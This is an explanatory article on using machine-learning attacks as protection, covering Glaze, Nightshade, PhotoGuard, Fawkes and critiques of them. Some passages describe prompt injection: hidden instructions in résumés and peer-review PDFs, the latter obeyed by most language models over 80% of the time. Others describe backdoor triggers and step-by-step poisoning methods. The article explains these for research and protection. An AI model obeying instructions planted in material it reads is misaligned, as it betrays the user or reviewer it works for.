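# Using machine learning attacks as protection: poisoning, adversarial perturbations, backdoors and prompt injection

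## Attack techniques and how they can be used for protection

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Most of the field treats the attacks purely as a danger, but since the late 2010s a growing number of researchers have used the same techniques for protection. A painter can use a program such as Glaze to alter an image before posting it, so that an image generator learns her style badly. A company can train a secret response into a model and later use it as evidence that a rival copied the model. Researchers have also tried using attack techniques to protect photographs, datasets and computer networks.

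The usual terms for attack and defence are confusing when defenders use attack techniques. Here, the *protector* is the party that uses an attack technique to defend its work, data, model or system, and the *opponent* is the party whose unwanted use or attack the protector wants to stop. "Attacker" still means someone trying to do harm.

### Four attack techniques

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, that training sets. The developer runs examples through the model and computes a *loss*, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the right answer. The *gradient* of the loss gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly. The developer shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process. *Fine-tuning*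 continues training an existing model on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. For instance, someone can fine-tune a general image generator on a few dozen pictures of one person so that it can produce that person's face.

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an input, computed to make a model err while a person notices little or nothing. The attacker uses the gradient too, but leaves the parameters alone and calculates how the loss would change if the input changed. The simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step:

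x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original picture, L is the loss, and ∇ₓL is the gradient with respect to each pixel value. The attack moves every value up or down by the same small amount ε, whichever increases the loss. The limit ε is called the *perturbation budget*. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so shifts too faint to see can add up to a large change in the output. Stronger methods take many smaller steps and bring the picture back within the budget after each one. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the standard everyday example, in which researchers put black and white stickers on road signs and a sign classifier misread them. Drivers can see the stickers but can still read the signs.

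*Data poisoning* means altering training data so that a model trained on it behaves differently. Spam filters were an early target. In 2008, researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words common in legitimate email. A filter trained on these messages learned to associate ordinary words with spam and began to block legitimate email, which made it nearly useless.

A *backdoor* is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the *trigger*. In the first backdoor attack, from 2017, the attackers added a small patch to some of the training images and relabelled those images as a class of their choice. The trained model then assigned any picture with the patch to that class. Later researchers used sunglasses and earrings as triggers in face recognition systems. Ordinary testing tends to miss a backdoor because the model works normally on inputs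 without the trigger.

*Prompt injection* means placing text in material that a language model reads so that the model follows the text as an instruction. It works because the model receives its user's request and the outside material as one stream of text. Job applicants have tried to influence automated sorting systems by hiding instructions in their résumés. *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers* (Schneier, 2025) compares this with similar tricks by scientists.

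These techniques overlap. Most backdoors get into a model through poisoned data, and a perturbed image can act as poison if it ends up in a training set. It is more useful to distinguish the techniques by when they take effect. Perturbation and prompt injection act on a trained model through its input, whereas poisoning has no effect until someone trains a model on the altered data.

### Reversing the roles

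Critics of adversarial machine learning helped make the case for using attacks as protection. In *Adversarial for Good*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) argued that attacks could give people some relief from the machine learning systems that watch and classify them, and asked why so few specialists were building tools for that purpose. They read the broader impact statements in 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from a major conference in 2020. In 62 of them, the authors treated a model's robustness as good in itself, whatever the model was for. In 38, the authors assumed that attackers are bad and defenders good, and in only 8 did they reject that assumption. The statements are weak evidence of what researchers value, since 58 mostly restated the paper's conclusions, but they do show what the default assumption was.

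*Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues, 2023) called attacks "neutral tools" whose effects depend on context and intent. By August 2026, the work on images alone filled a long survey, *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It identified five research communities that had arrived largely independently at the idea of using attacks for protection. Their aims were to block face recognition, to make images useless for training, to disrupt image generators, to keep automated programs out of websites, and to trace where data, models and images came from.

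In peer review, attackers and defenders both used hidden prompts within a year. In July 2025, *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) reported on 18 manuscripts with hidden instructions to AI reviewers. Some such manuscripts asked for "a positive review only" in white text, according to press coverage that Schneier quotes. Also in July, the organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) added a statement to its *Publication Ethics* that hidden prompts are misconduct if meant to win a favourable review but acceptable if meant to detect AI-written reviews.

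The following year, the organisers hid an instruction in the PDF of each submitted paper telling any language model to include two phrases in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. In tests, most leading models complied more than 80% of the time. The organisers checked only reviewers who had agreed to use no language model at all, and a person inspected every match. They flagged 795 reviews by 506 people, about 1% of all reviews. They also rejected 497 papers because a reviewer attached to each had broken the agreement. Any particular pair of phrases had less than a one in ten billion chance of being selected, so an honest reviewer was very unlikely to write both by accident. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of even one false match across all the reviews they checked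 at 0.0001.

### The general condition for protection

Zhang and colleagues express what most visual protections have in common in two conditions. Let x be the original item and T(x) the protected version that the protector releases. The protection should satisfy

d(x, T(x)) ≤ ε  and  F(g(T(x))) ≠ y.

The left-hand condition keeps the distance d between the original and the protected version within the budget ε, so that people can still enjoy the picture. In the right-hand condition, F is the unwanted system, y is the output its operator wants, and g is whatever happens to the item before it reaches the system, such as compression, resizing or a deliberate attempt at *purification* (removing the perturbation while keeping the useful content). For a face recogniser, y is the person's identity. For a model trained on scraped pictures, F must include the whole training process, and failure means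 that the resulting model works badly.

Most of the difficulty comes from the opponent's freedom to choose g, the processing applied to the image, and F, the model. A protector who tests her image only without further processing, and only on her own copy of a model, has met the condition for just one g and one F. The two conditions also conflict, because a larger budget allows a stronger signal but damages the picture, while a fainter signal is more easily lost in processing.

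Tracing is the exception because a hidden mark in an image or a model doesn't have to make anything fail. The second condition becomes V(g(T(x))) = 1, where V is a test that should still detect the mark after processing.

### One photograph, from release to misuse

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the framework with a portrait photo. The owner controls everything about the picture before she posts it. She can choose the technique and how much it may alter the image, and try again if her skin looks blotchy. However, she cannot see which systems will process the photo.

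Once the owner uploads her perturbed photo, the hosting platform may compress it again before anybody misuses it, which alone can erase fine pixel noise. A recognition service may then index the face and link it to her name, using a model that the service's operator chooses and can replace at any time. A scraper may add the photo to a training collection, where another company decides how to clean the data and what to train. Someone else may give the photo to an image generator and ask for scenes that never happened. The owner has no technical control over any of this, and she can't improve the perturbation in copies that are already circulating.

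The protector is in a better position at two other points. Before automated programs can reach the photo, the platform can make them pass a test meant to admit only humans, and it can change the test the next day if programs learn to solve it. Later, when the owner wants to show where an image came from or how someone used it, she can choose when to run her check and how much of her secret to reveal. The objection that the protector has only one move therefore applies fully to a perturbation in a published image, but much less to an access test that the protector keeps running.

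### Surrogate models and transfer

The owner cannot inspect the system she wants to defeat, so she computes her perturbation on a *surrogate model*, a stand-in she can inspect. She then relies on *transfer*, the tendency of a perturbation computed on one model to work on another. Researchers do not fully understand transfer, but Vassilev and colleagues report evidence that different models learn overlapping boundaries between categories, so an input pushed across the boundary in one model often crosses it in another. They also cite work in which success depended on how vulnerable the target already was and how complex the surrogate was.

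Transfer is convenient for an attacker because it avoids the need to steal a model, but an attacker who can query the target has other options when transfer fails. Recent query-based methods often need fewer than 1,000 queries, and the attacker can adjust after each failed attempt and stop after one success. The owner of a portrait usually gets no such feedback. Her perturbation has to work on every service that might process the photo, and perhaps on models that don't exist yet.

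Researchers call a test *white-box* when the person computing the perturbation has full access to the target model, and *black-box* when they have none. White-box tests are demanding for someone defending a model, because a model that withstands an attacker with full access should withstand weaker attackers too. They are easier for someone using a perturbation as protection, since success shows only that it works if the opponent runs the model it was built for. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat black-box transfer as the demanding standard for protection. Of the 34 methods they list against unwanted image generation, they grade 8 as black-box. Two of the 34 were tried on commercial generation services, and a third used an outside recognition service to score its results. None had a record of sustained use. There is little evidence on whether the other methods would work outside the laboratory.

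### What counts as sound protection

Attacks have often beaten defences in machine learning research, but that doesn't mean a protector who uses an attack is likely to succeed. Vassilev and colleagues recount how researchers broke 10 methods for detecting adversarial inputs in one project and 13 proposed defences in another. The attackers in those studies moved last. They studied each defence and then designed an *adaptive attack*, one built with knowledge of the particular protection it has to defeat. When a protected photograph is published, the protector's opponent moves last. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the protector has to commit to a protection at release, while the opponent has the item in hand and unlimited attempts. Success against an opponent who doesn't know about the protection is therefore weak evidence that it will work against one who does.

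Sound protection must work against an opponent who knows the method but not the secret (a key, a trigger or a chosen phrase). Cryptographers have long judged ciphers by the same rule, since methods leak and keys are easier to replace. The protection also must not give anyone a new way to do harm. Al-Maliki and colleagues include a similar requirement in their definition of the field, which covers only work "not introducing new kinds of societal harm". Zhang and colleagues, for example, warn that evidence of origin becomes another target for attack, because someone who can forge a mark can attribute an image to a person who had nothing to do with it.

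The hidden prompts in peer review do badly on the first requirement. Agarwal and colleagues say the measure is not hard to circumvent, and it was public knowledge for almost the entire review period. The random phrases protected honest reviewers from false accusation but did not stop a careful cheat from finding and deleting the instruction, though the organisers still caught 506 people.

A later conference shows what can go wrong with the second requirement. NeurIPS, another large machine learning meeting, planted hidden prompts in 2026. *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Sören Auer found one in a paper he was reviewing, assumed that its authors had put it there, and at first rejected the paper. He withdrew the objection after finding another prompt in a second paper. The first paper's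 authors were *bystanders*, people affected by a protection who are neither protector nor opponent. The harm was accidental, but the same confusion may be easy to exploit, because a reviewer who learns to ignore hidden prompts could also ignore one that a paper's authors planted.

Researchers disagree about how much failure on either requirement is tolerable. Defenders of tools such as Glaze hold that imperfect protection is worthwhile because it makes misuse harder, even if a determined opponent can get past it. Critics answer that an opponent can keep a published image and remove its protection later. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models* (2026) supports this criticism by showing that ordinary image-to-image models defeated eight schemes. People who plant *ownership marks*, response patterns that serve as evidence of copying, expect a secret trigger to give them an advantage, since an opponent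 has to search for something they already know. Others worry that attackers can find and use the planted weakness, even if it was put there for a good reason.

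## The case for imperfect protection: Glaze and Nightshade

Glaze and Nightshade are free programs that artists run on their pictures before posting them. Shawn Shan, Ben Zhao and colleagues at the University of Chicago released Glaze in March 2023 and Nightshade later. They told users that Glaze was not a permanent solution and that a future attack could defeat it. They released it anyway because artists were losing work every day and the alternatives were slow or depended on the goodwill of AI companies. In their view, a tool that makes copying harder does some good even if its makers later have to repair it.

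Shan, Cryan and colleagues first tackled *style mimicry*, which they describe in *Glaze* (2023). Someone downloads about 20 works by one artist, fine-tunes an open image generator on them, and generates new pictures in that artist's style. The fine-tuning took 18 minutes on average on an old consumer graphics card. A Reddit user did this to the American artist Hollie Mengert and published the resulting model. In the slides for their conference talk, Shan and colleagues cited Kelly McKernan, a painter who lives on commissions and prints and posts sample work online. More than 50 of McKernan's paintings ended up in LAION-5B, a public collection of about five billion web images, without consent, payment or credit.

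The team surveyed 1,207 people, nearly all of them artists. 97% expected mimicry to reduce job security for some artists, and 24% thought it had already affected their own. More than 95% posted their work online. About half of those had cut back on posting or expected to, and 55% of that group thought doing so would significantly affect their careers. Artists campaigning against AI companies helped distribute the survey, so the respondents were probably more worried than artists in general. But artists face a dilemma whatever the exact percentages. Shan explained in UChicago CS's *UChicago Scientists Develop New Tool to Protect Artists from AI Mimicry* that artists had started taking pictures down or posting only low-resolution copies, which hurts them because they get jobs by showing their work.

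### How Glaze works

An image generator of this kind has a *feature extractor*, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called *features*. These represent what is in the picture and where, as well as its colours and brushwork. During fine-tuning, the generator learns to associate the words of a caption, including the artist's name, with the picture's features. Glaze changes the picture slightly so that its features represent somebody else's style.

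Similar tools already existed against face recognition, but they worked badly on art. They pushed a picture's features away from the original in any direction, using much of the perturbation budget on features unrelated to style, such as the position of a tree. Ideally, Glaze would change only the style features, but nobody can define style mathematically, and it shows up differently in every picture. Shan and colleagues therefore made a second version of the same picture in another style. The two versions have nearly the same content, so most of the difference between their features is a difference in style.

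Glaze starts by choosing the target style. It averages the features of the artist's works, does the same for a large set of known styles, and measures how far each of those is from the artist's own. It keeps the styles between the 50th and 75th percentile of distance and picks one at random. A style that is too close would be useless, since an impressionist whose work drifted towards Fauvism might look much the same to most people. Next, an existing image model redraws the picture in the target style, for example as an oil painting by Van Gogh. The artist never publishes this version. Glaze uses it only as a guide for the last step, which computes the perturbation:

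min over δ of Dist(Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T))), subject to |δ| < p

Here x is the original artwork and δ is the perturbation that Glaze adds to it. Φ is the feature extractor, T is the target style, and Ω(x, T) is the artwork redrawn in that style. Dist measures the distance between two sets of features. The perturbation budget is p, written as ε in the earlier formulas. Glaze measures the perturbation's size with LPIPS, a score that estimates how different two pictures look to a person. The program takes 500 small steps, each moving the features of x + δ closer to those of the redrawn version, with a penalty whenever the change becomes too visible. Processing one picture took 1.2 minutes on a good graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor.

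Glaze can protect an artist even if it moves the features only part of the way to the target style. An image generator's output varies continuously, so even a partial shift shows up in the picture, whereas a face recogniser picks one name from a list and a small shift often leaves its answer unchanged. For example, portraits with some of Van Gogh's thick brushstrokes are of little use to someone who wants to sell imitations of a realist portrait painter.

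### What the tests of Glaze found

Four living artists each gave the team between 26 and 34 works that had never been public, and the team added works by 195 historical painters. The team then acted as the attacker, fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2.1, a leading open generator at the time, on each artist's pictures with and without Glaze. Artists from the survey compared four imitations with four originals and rated the protection on a five-point scale. The table shows the share who rated it successful or very successful at a budget of 0.05.

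| Situation | Protection rated successful |
|---|---|
| No Glaze, living artists | 4.6% |
| Glaze on all works, living artists | 94.3% |
| Glaze on all works, historical artists | 93.3% |
| Opponent uses a different feature extractor | over 90% |
| Only a quarter of the works have Glaze | 87.2% |
| Commercial mimicry service (Scenario) | over 92% |
| Opponent adds noise or compression, then repairs the output | over 85% |
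| Opponent retrains the feature extractor to resist Glaze | over 88% |

The artists knew they were rating a protection tool, which may have made them generous, though they gave very low scores when Glaze was absent. A bigger concern is that they counted an ugly imitation as a success for Glaze, even when it was ugly because the opponent had added noise to the training images. That is reasonable if the opponent wants something to sell. But the high scores in the last two rows partly reflect how crude the countermeasures were, and an opponent who cleaned the images more gently might do much better.

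Artists were willing to accept visible changes. More than 92% said they would post pictures altered at a budget of 0.05, and almost a third would accept 0.2, where the changes are obvious. Many said they already used watermarks or reduced the resolution, so their online copies were damaged anyway.

Glaze can't protect pictures that somebody downloaded before the artist used it. This is a serious limit for established artists, whose old work is enough to imitate them. It matters less for artists whose style is still changing. Over 81% of the artists surveyed said their style had changed during their career, and half of these were less concerned about theft of their old styles. More than 40% of those with work online expected to increase the amount by over 25% within a year. A few years of protection could be worth a lot to these artists, even if it fails later.

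### How Nightshade works

Glaze is designed for cases where the opponent trains on a small set of pictures, most of them protected. It does little against a company that trains a general model on hundreds of millions of images. Nightshade is meant to deter such companies by making scraping risky. Zhao told The Chicago Maroon that it was an "offensive deterrent", whereas Glaze was a defence. If enough people poison their pictures, a company that ignores their wishes may end up with a model that draws cats when users ask for dogs.

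Before *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), most researchers thought poisoning such a model was hopeless, because attacks on image classifiers often needed to control 5% to 20% of the training data, which would mean tens of millions of images. *Nightshade* pointed out that the poison only has to outweigh the examples of one concept, and most concepts have few examples, which the team calls *concept sparsity*. They counted words in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a widely used set of 600 million images. Over 92% of the nouns each appeared in fewer than 0.04% of the captions. "Dragon" appeared in 0.049% and "anime" in 0.027%. Even after adding images with related captions, over 92% of concepts each accounted for less than 0.2% of the set.

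The simplest attack is to post pictures of cats labelled as dogs. In tests this worked with 500 to 1,000 pictures per concept, but an automatic check that compares pictures with their captions catches most of them. Nightshade makes poison that passes such checks more often. To turn dogs into cats, it first collects real, correctly captioned pictures of dogs and keeps those whose captions are most clearly about dogs. It then asks an image generator for "a photo of a cat" many times over. Finally, it pairs each dog picture x with one of the generated cat pictures a and looks for a perturbation:

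min over δ of D(F(x + δ), F(a)), subject to ‖δ‖ < p

F is the feature extractor of a surrogate model, D is a distance between features, and p is again the budget, set at 0.07 in LPIPS. The resulting image looks like a dog to a person and its caption describes a dog, but its features are close to those of a cat. A model that trains on it learns to associate the word "dog" with cat features.

A few such images can outweigh many ordinary ones because they all push the model's parameters in the same direction. Ordinary pictures show dogs of all sizes in all sorts of settings, with varied captions, so each pushes the parameters in a slightly different direction and much of the effect cancels out. Generating the cat pictures with a model helps keep the poisoned images' effect consistent, since the pictures match how a model already represents a cat.

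### What the tests of Nightshade found

The team attacked 121 concepts (91 objects and 30 art styles). It trained one generator from scratch on a million images and updated three existing ones, including Stable Diffusion XL, on 100,000 new images each. With 50 poisoned images per concept, the models drew the wrong thing about 70% to 80% of the time, and with 200, more than 84% of the time. The main measure was an automatic classifier, but the team also paid 185 people to rate how well 20 generated pictures matched their prompts. Even the pictures that passed as correct were often useless, such as a dog with six legs. When the team built the poison on one model and used it against another, 200 images still gave a success rate of at least 72%.

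A hundred poisoned images were enough when the clean training data consisted of 100,000 or a million images, but Shan and colleagues also found that the number needed rises in proportion to the amount of clean data about a concept, and averages about 2% of it. If a model is trained from scratch on all 600 million images of LAION-Aesthetic, a concept that appears in 0.2% of them has 1.2 million related images. If the same ratio holds at that scale, an attack would take about 24,000 poisoned images. A large group of artists could produce that many, but one person probably couldn't. But companies often update existing models instead of training new ones, and those updates are easier to poison.

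The damage spreads to related concepts, an effect the team calls *bleed-through*. After Stable Diffusion XL trained on 200 poisoned images for one concept, it failed on that concept 96% of the time. It failed 94% of the time on the closest concepts, such as synonyms, 79% on the next closest group and 36% on the group after that. For distant concepts the rate was 5%, about the same as a clean model's. Poisoning "fantasy art" also spoiled pictures in the style of Michael Whelan, a well-known fantasy artist, although the prompt didn't mention fantasy. Because of bleed-through, a company can't avoid the poison by replacing "dog" with "big puppy" in its users' prompts. Bleed-through also worsens the pictures of people who had no part in the scraping.

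Poisoning many concepts at once can ruin a whole model. The Nightshade team poisoned 250 concepts in Stable Diffusion XL with 100 images each, then prompted it for concepts they hadn't targeted. Output quality fell below that of an image generator from 2017. However, this took 25,000 poisoned images, and the team's usual update set had only 100,000 clean ones, so ruining a commercial model would be much harder.

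Poisoned pictures could deter companies even without ruining a model. A company that trains on them by accident can do little except go back to an older version, because methods for making a model forget specific data don't yet work well at this scale. If the company learns to spot poisoned pictures and leaves them out, the artists get what they wanted. Shan and colleagues hope that companies will find it easier to pay for licensed pictures. The deterrent is weaker if a company can easily remove the poison and keep the picture, and researchers have since built removal tools.

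### PhotoGuard and protection against editing

Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues at MIT applied similar reasoning to faked photographs. In *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023), they accept that nobody can prevent all malicious editing, since people can still use Photoshop. Image generators had made convincing fakes easy to produce, and the team wanted to make them harder again. Their tool, PhotoGuard, adds a perturbation to a photo that disrupts AI editing. The simpler version pushes the features a model extracts from the photo towards those of a plain grey image. The stronger version targets the whole editing process so that the final output is grey, but this needs so much memory that the team had to compute the perturbation using only a few of the editing steps.

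They tested it on 60 edits with Stable Diffusion 1.5. In one example, a user asked the model to turn a photo of two men at a tennis match into a wedding photo. With the simpler protection, the men still appeared in wedding suits, though the picture had visible flaws. With the stronger one, the suits did not appear. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect.

PhotoGuard needs access to the model it is meant to disrupt, which is a problem now that many people edit photos with closed commercial services. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested the existing methods against such services and found that none worked. Salman and colleagues had proposed making the companies that build image models responsible for the protection, instead of individual users. That would solve the access problem, but the protection would then depend on the companies' cooperation. Glaze and Nightshade were meant to work without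 that cooperation.

### How many artists use these tools

Glaze had more than 740,000 downloads by June 2023, and Nightshade had 250,000 in its first five days. By June 2025 the two had almost nine million downloads between them, according to the University of Cambridge, whose researchers had just helped build one of the removal tools. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, because one artist may download several versions and another may never run the program. But they show that demand was far greater than it is for most research software.

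Since August 2023, The Glaze Project has offered WebGlaze for artists without a computer that can run Glaze. It does the computation on rented servers and works from a phone. Research grants pay for it, and any human artist who doesn't use generative AI can ask for a free invitation. The latest version listed in The Glaze Project's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI* is Glaze 2.2 for Windows, which supports newer graphics cards.

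There is little information on what artists were doing in 2026. For *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States, about half of whom were involved in fan communities. One had stopped posting online and shared work only in person. Another had seen writers put requests not to scrape at the top of their stories but doubted that these would stop anyone. A third thought most people used poisoning tools to spoil datasets, but he liked them because he looked forward to the strange pictures that spoiled models might produce. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, but they suggest that some artists still see withdrawal as the only reliable choice, three years after Glaze came out.

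### The Glaze team's reply to its critics

*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando, Carlini and Tramèr, 2024) describes a way around Glaze called noisy upscaling, which adds a lot of random noise to a protected picture and then has an image model repair it. The researchers told the Glaze team before publishing. The Glaze Project thanked them and accepted much of the technical result, and its own tests confirmed that the method affected the first version of Glaze significantly and version 2.0 somewhat. The project then released version 2.1, which was meant to resist the attack, and said a stronger update would follow.

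The Glaze team read the paper as implying that an imperfect tool is worse than none, and disagreed. It argued that virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters also fail sometimes, and people are right to keep using them. Because artists are harmed daily, the team said, a tool can help a great deal before anyone breaks it. When new attacks appear, the team will update Glaze and artists will run their pictures through it again, though the team acknowledged that this would "probably not" be perfect.

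Glaze is only partly like a virus scanner or spam filter. A spam filter checks each message when it arrives, so an update helps with everything that comes in afterwards. An update to Glaze helps protect new pictures and old ones that nobody has copied yet, but not the copies that scrapers already have. The comparison therefore works best for an artist who posts often and whose opponents want her latest work, and worst for one whose best-known pictures have been online for years.

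In its reply, the team also argues that the more of the Glaze perturbation noisy upscaling removes, the more of the artist's own detail it destroys, because it replaces many of the picture's original pixels with a model's guesses. That detail is what the opponent wanted to learn. The argument is plausible for heavily textured paintings, but the team concedes that it is much less true of smooth, flat styles such as anime and cartoons, which have little fine detail to lose and which image models have already learned well. After the critics shared their code, the team added that this code produced better pictures than the version the team had written for its own tests. So the damage that removal does to a picture seems to vary a good deal from one artist to another, and some of the people most exposed to mimicry get the least protection.

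### The argument from unequal power

Artists can put their names on opt-out lists or add a "do not crawl" instruction to their websites, but companies don't have to comply. Large companies have promised to respect such instructions, while smaller ones have little reason to, and artists can't reliably check who does. Shan and colleagues see Nightshade as a way to give artists some leverage in the meantime.

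This reasoning predates image generators. *POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) proposed "protective optimization technologies", tools that let people affected by an automated system change its behaviour from outside. Most research on fairness had assumed that the company running a system would fix it, but *POTs* pointed out that the company may not know how, or may profit from the harm. One of the paper's examples is a poisoning attack, simulated with 1,000 German loan records, in which volunteers took out ten carefully chosen loans and repaid them. After the bank retrained its model, it wrongly refused nine fewer people with little money in their accounts. It also granted more loans to people who couldn't repay, so the poisoning moved some of the harm to the bank.

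Albert and colleagues give another reason why security research tends to favour the powerful. Machine learning is most useful to whoever has the most data and computing power, often a government or a large company. If researchers make every model harder to attack, they also make it harder for people to resist models used to watch or exploit them. Someone who accepts this argument will judge Glaze less strictly than a bank's security system, because an artist who stops using it has few other defences.

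The argument gives artists a good reason to try such tools, but it isn't evidence that the tools work. Kulynych and colleagues called their own tools "weapons of the geek" for the people least able to cope with harmful systems, yet warned that the side with the most knowledge and resources usually has the most effective weapons in an arms race. For Glaze, that side may well be the companies. The University of Chicago team reduces the imbalance by doing the difficult work once and giving the result to everyone. But opponents can share a removal tool in the same way, so that people with no special skill can use it.

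### What would show that copying became more expensive

"Raising the cost" is a claim that researchers could measure. Let c₀ be the cost of imitating an artist from unprotected pictures, and c₁ the lowest cost of an equally good imitation from protected ones, including the cost of removing the protection. Let v be what the imitation is worth to the opponent. Protection changes the opponent's decision only when

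c₀ < v < c₁.

The Glaze paper puts c₀ at roughly 18 minutes of computing plus some know-how. Protecting 20 pictures on an ordinary processor takes an artist almost two and a half hours, although the program runs unattended. For Glaze to be worthwhile, c₁ has to be well above 18 minutes for a typical opponent. Early on it probably was, because most people who copied styles didn't know how to get around the protection. Once somebody publishes a good removal program, c₁ may be only slightly more than c₀, at least for artists whose style survives the cleaning.

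A convincing test would give skilled people a fixed amount of time and money to imitate a set of artists, some protected and some not, with any public tool they liked. Judges who didn't know which artists had used Glaze would then rate the imitations. Researchers could also check whether websites that share style-copying models have fewer models of artists who use Glaze than of equally popular artists who don't, though they would have to account for the fact that the artists most at risk may be the first to install Glaze.

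The best evidence for Nightshade would come from companies that found poisoned concepts in a model they had already released, started leaving protected pictures out of their training sets, or paid for licences because cleaning scraped data had become too expensive. Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade only on models they had trained or updated themselves.

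## The case that published protections can be removed later

Critics of tools like Glaze argue that the opponent has the advantage of moving second. An artist has to choose her perturbation before she publishes a picture, and copies may stay on hard disks or in web archives for years. The protection fails if even one removal tool or new model defeats it. This second-mover argument also assumes, though critics say so less often, that the picture will still be worth something to the opponent by then.

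That assumption is safest for faces, and researchers first set out the argument in full for face recognition.

### How Fawkes altered photographs

*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way for people to keep posting photos without helping strangers to recognise them. It was designed to counter companies like Clearview AI, which had collected more than three billion photos from the web. Such a company trains a facial recognition model on a woman's online photos, then tries to match a new picture of her, perhaps from a street camera. She can't control the new picture, so Fawkes alters her online photos, and a model trained on them learns a false version of her face.

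Fawkes compares her photos with those of randomly chosen people in a public dataset and picks the person whose features are least like hers. It then pairs each of her photos x with a photo x_T of that person and computes a perturbation, which the team calls a cloak:

min over δ of Dist(Φ(x_T), Φ(x + δ)), subject to |δ| < ρ

Φ is a feature extractor, as in Glaze, and ρ is the perturbation budget. The recogniser stores features close to a stranger's under her name. The features of the street camera's picture are far from those, so the recogniser matches the picture to another person whose stored features are closer. This requires enough other people in the database. Fawkes protected the user 68% of the time when the database held only two people, and over 99% of the time when it held more than six.

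Protection was perfect when the user and the company had the same feature extractor. With different extractors, an ordinary cloak moved the features much less. The team therefore computed cloaks on an extractor trained to resist perturbations, expecting that a change strong enough to move a robust model's features would move other models' features too. This raised protection to at least 95%. They also tested the cloaks on commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Face++, using photos of one of the researchers. The stronger cloaks prevented recognition every time on all three services, while ordinary cloaks prevented it 100%, 34% and 0% of the time, respectively.

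Shan and colleagues looked for ways around their own tool, Fawkes. Blurring the photos or adding noise hurt the recogniser's general accuracy and left the cloak working. Protection fell to 64% against an extremely robust recogniser. A more visible cloak brought it back to 100%, but a user would have to know before posting that she needed it. The team admitted that the tool was not "future-proof" and called it a first step.

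Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, claimed that Fawkes had come too late and that his company could use it to train a better recogniser. Ben Zhao replied in the University of Chicago's *A new tool to protect yourself against facial recognition software* that this "does not work against a poisoning attack", because the company would not know which photos were cloaked. He also expected users' cloaked photos to eventually outnumber their old ones.

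### What later recognisers did to Fawkes

A year later, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, successfully tried something close to what Ton-That had suggested. A company can run Fawkes on a public collection of ordinary faces and train its recogniser to treat the cloaked and ordinary versions of each face as the same person. It can make as many examples as it likes because anyone can download Fawkes, and it doesn't need to know which of its scraped photos are cloaked.

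The researchers used more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities to test the original Fawkes, its April 2021 update and a similar tool called LowKey. Each test assumed that one celebrity had altered all of their online photos, and the results are averages over 20 celebrities. A standard recogniser misidentified protected people in 55% to 77% of new photos, compared with 8% for unprotected people. After the extra training, its error rate for protected people was no higher than for anyone else. The team also built a detector that found altered photos with 99.8% precision and recall. A company could use such a detector to discard a person's altered photos if it had others, and police could use one to single out people who had tried to hide.

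A company could also wait for newer recognisers that existing cloaks don't fool. The updated Fawkes caused a 100% error rate on the recogniser it targeted and also worked against several others, but it failed against MagFace, released a month before the update. LowKey worked against MagFace but not against a recogniser researchers built from CLIP, a general image model OpenAI released in the same month as LowKey. Nobody had trained either recogniser to resist cloaks. In a separate test on everyday objects, perturbations computed against leading models from 2015 fooled other models of that period but had almost no effect on later ones.

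Earlier work had treated poisoning as a single exchange, in which the user alters her photos, the company trains once, and somebody checks the result. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe a game with many rounds. The user posts new photos in each round, and the company may train on everything it has collected so far. A photo posted in round j stays protected only if

Fᵢ(x) ≠ y for every round i ≥ j.

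Fᵢ is the company's recogniser in round i, x is a new, unaltered photo of the user, and y is her identity. If the company finds a method that defeats all the cloaks up to round j, it can train on the photos from those rounds and ignore everything she posts afterwards, so improving the cloak no longer helps her. The team demonstrated this with a user who had altered half her photos with the old Fawkes and half with the new one. The new version alone had fooled the recogniser completely, but with the mixed photos the recogniser's error rate was only 6%.

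For this reason the researchers reject the idea of an arms race, in which each side can catch up with the other. A recogniser trained on photos of someone at 20 can still identify them at 30, so old photos stay useful for a long time. A single unaltered photo could also undo much of the protection, and most people already had some online. The researchers concluded that only legislation could help. Their tests made the company's job easier in some ways, because they used tidy datasets and protected one person at a time. But the tests also made it harder by counting only a correct first guess as recognition, when a list of 50 candidates might be enough for the police.

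The argument doesn't cover perturbations used after a recogniser has been installed, such as specially printed glasses worn in front of a camera. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also note that a tool with separate secret randomness for each user might stop a company from using examples it made itself to learn to resist the tool. Nobody had built such a tool, and it would still be vulnerable to a company that waited.

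### Testing the argument on art

Protection might work better for artists than for people hiding their faces, because artists' styles change and an imitator needs a picture that looks good. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested how well the argument that published protections can be removed later applies to artists.

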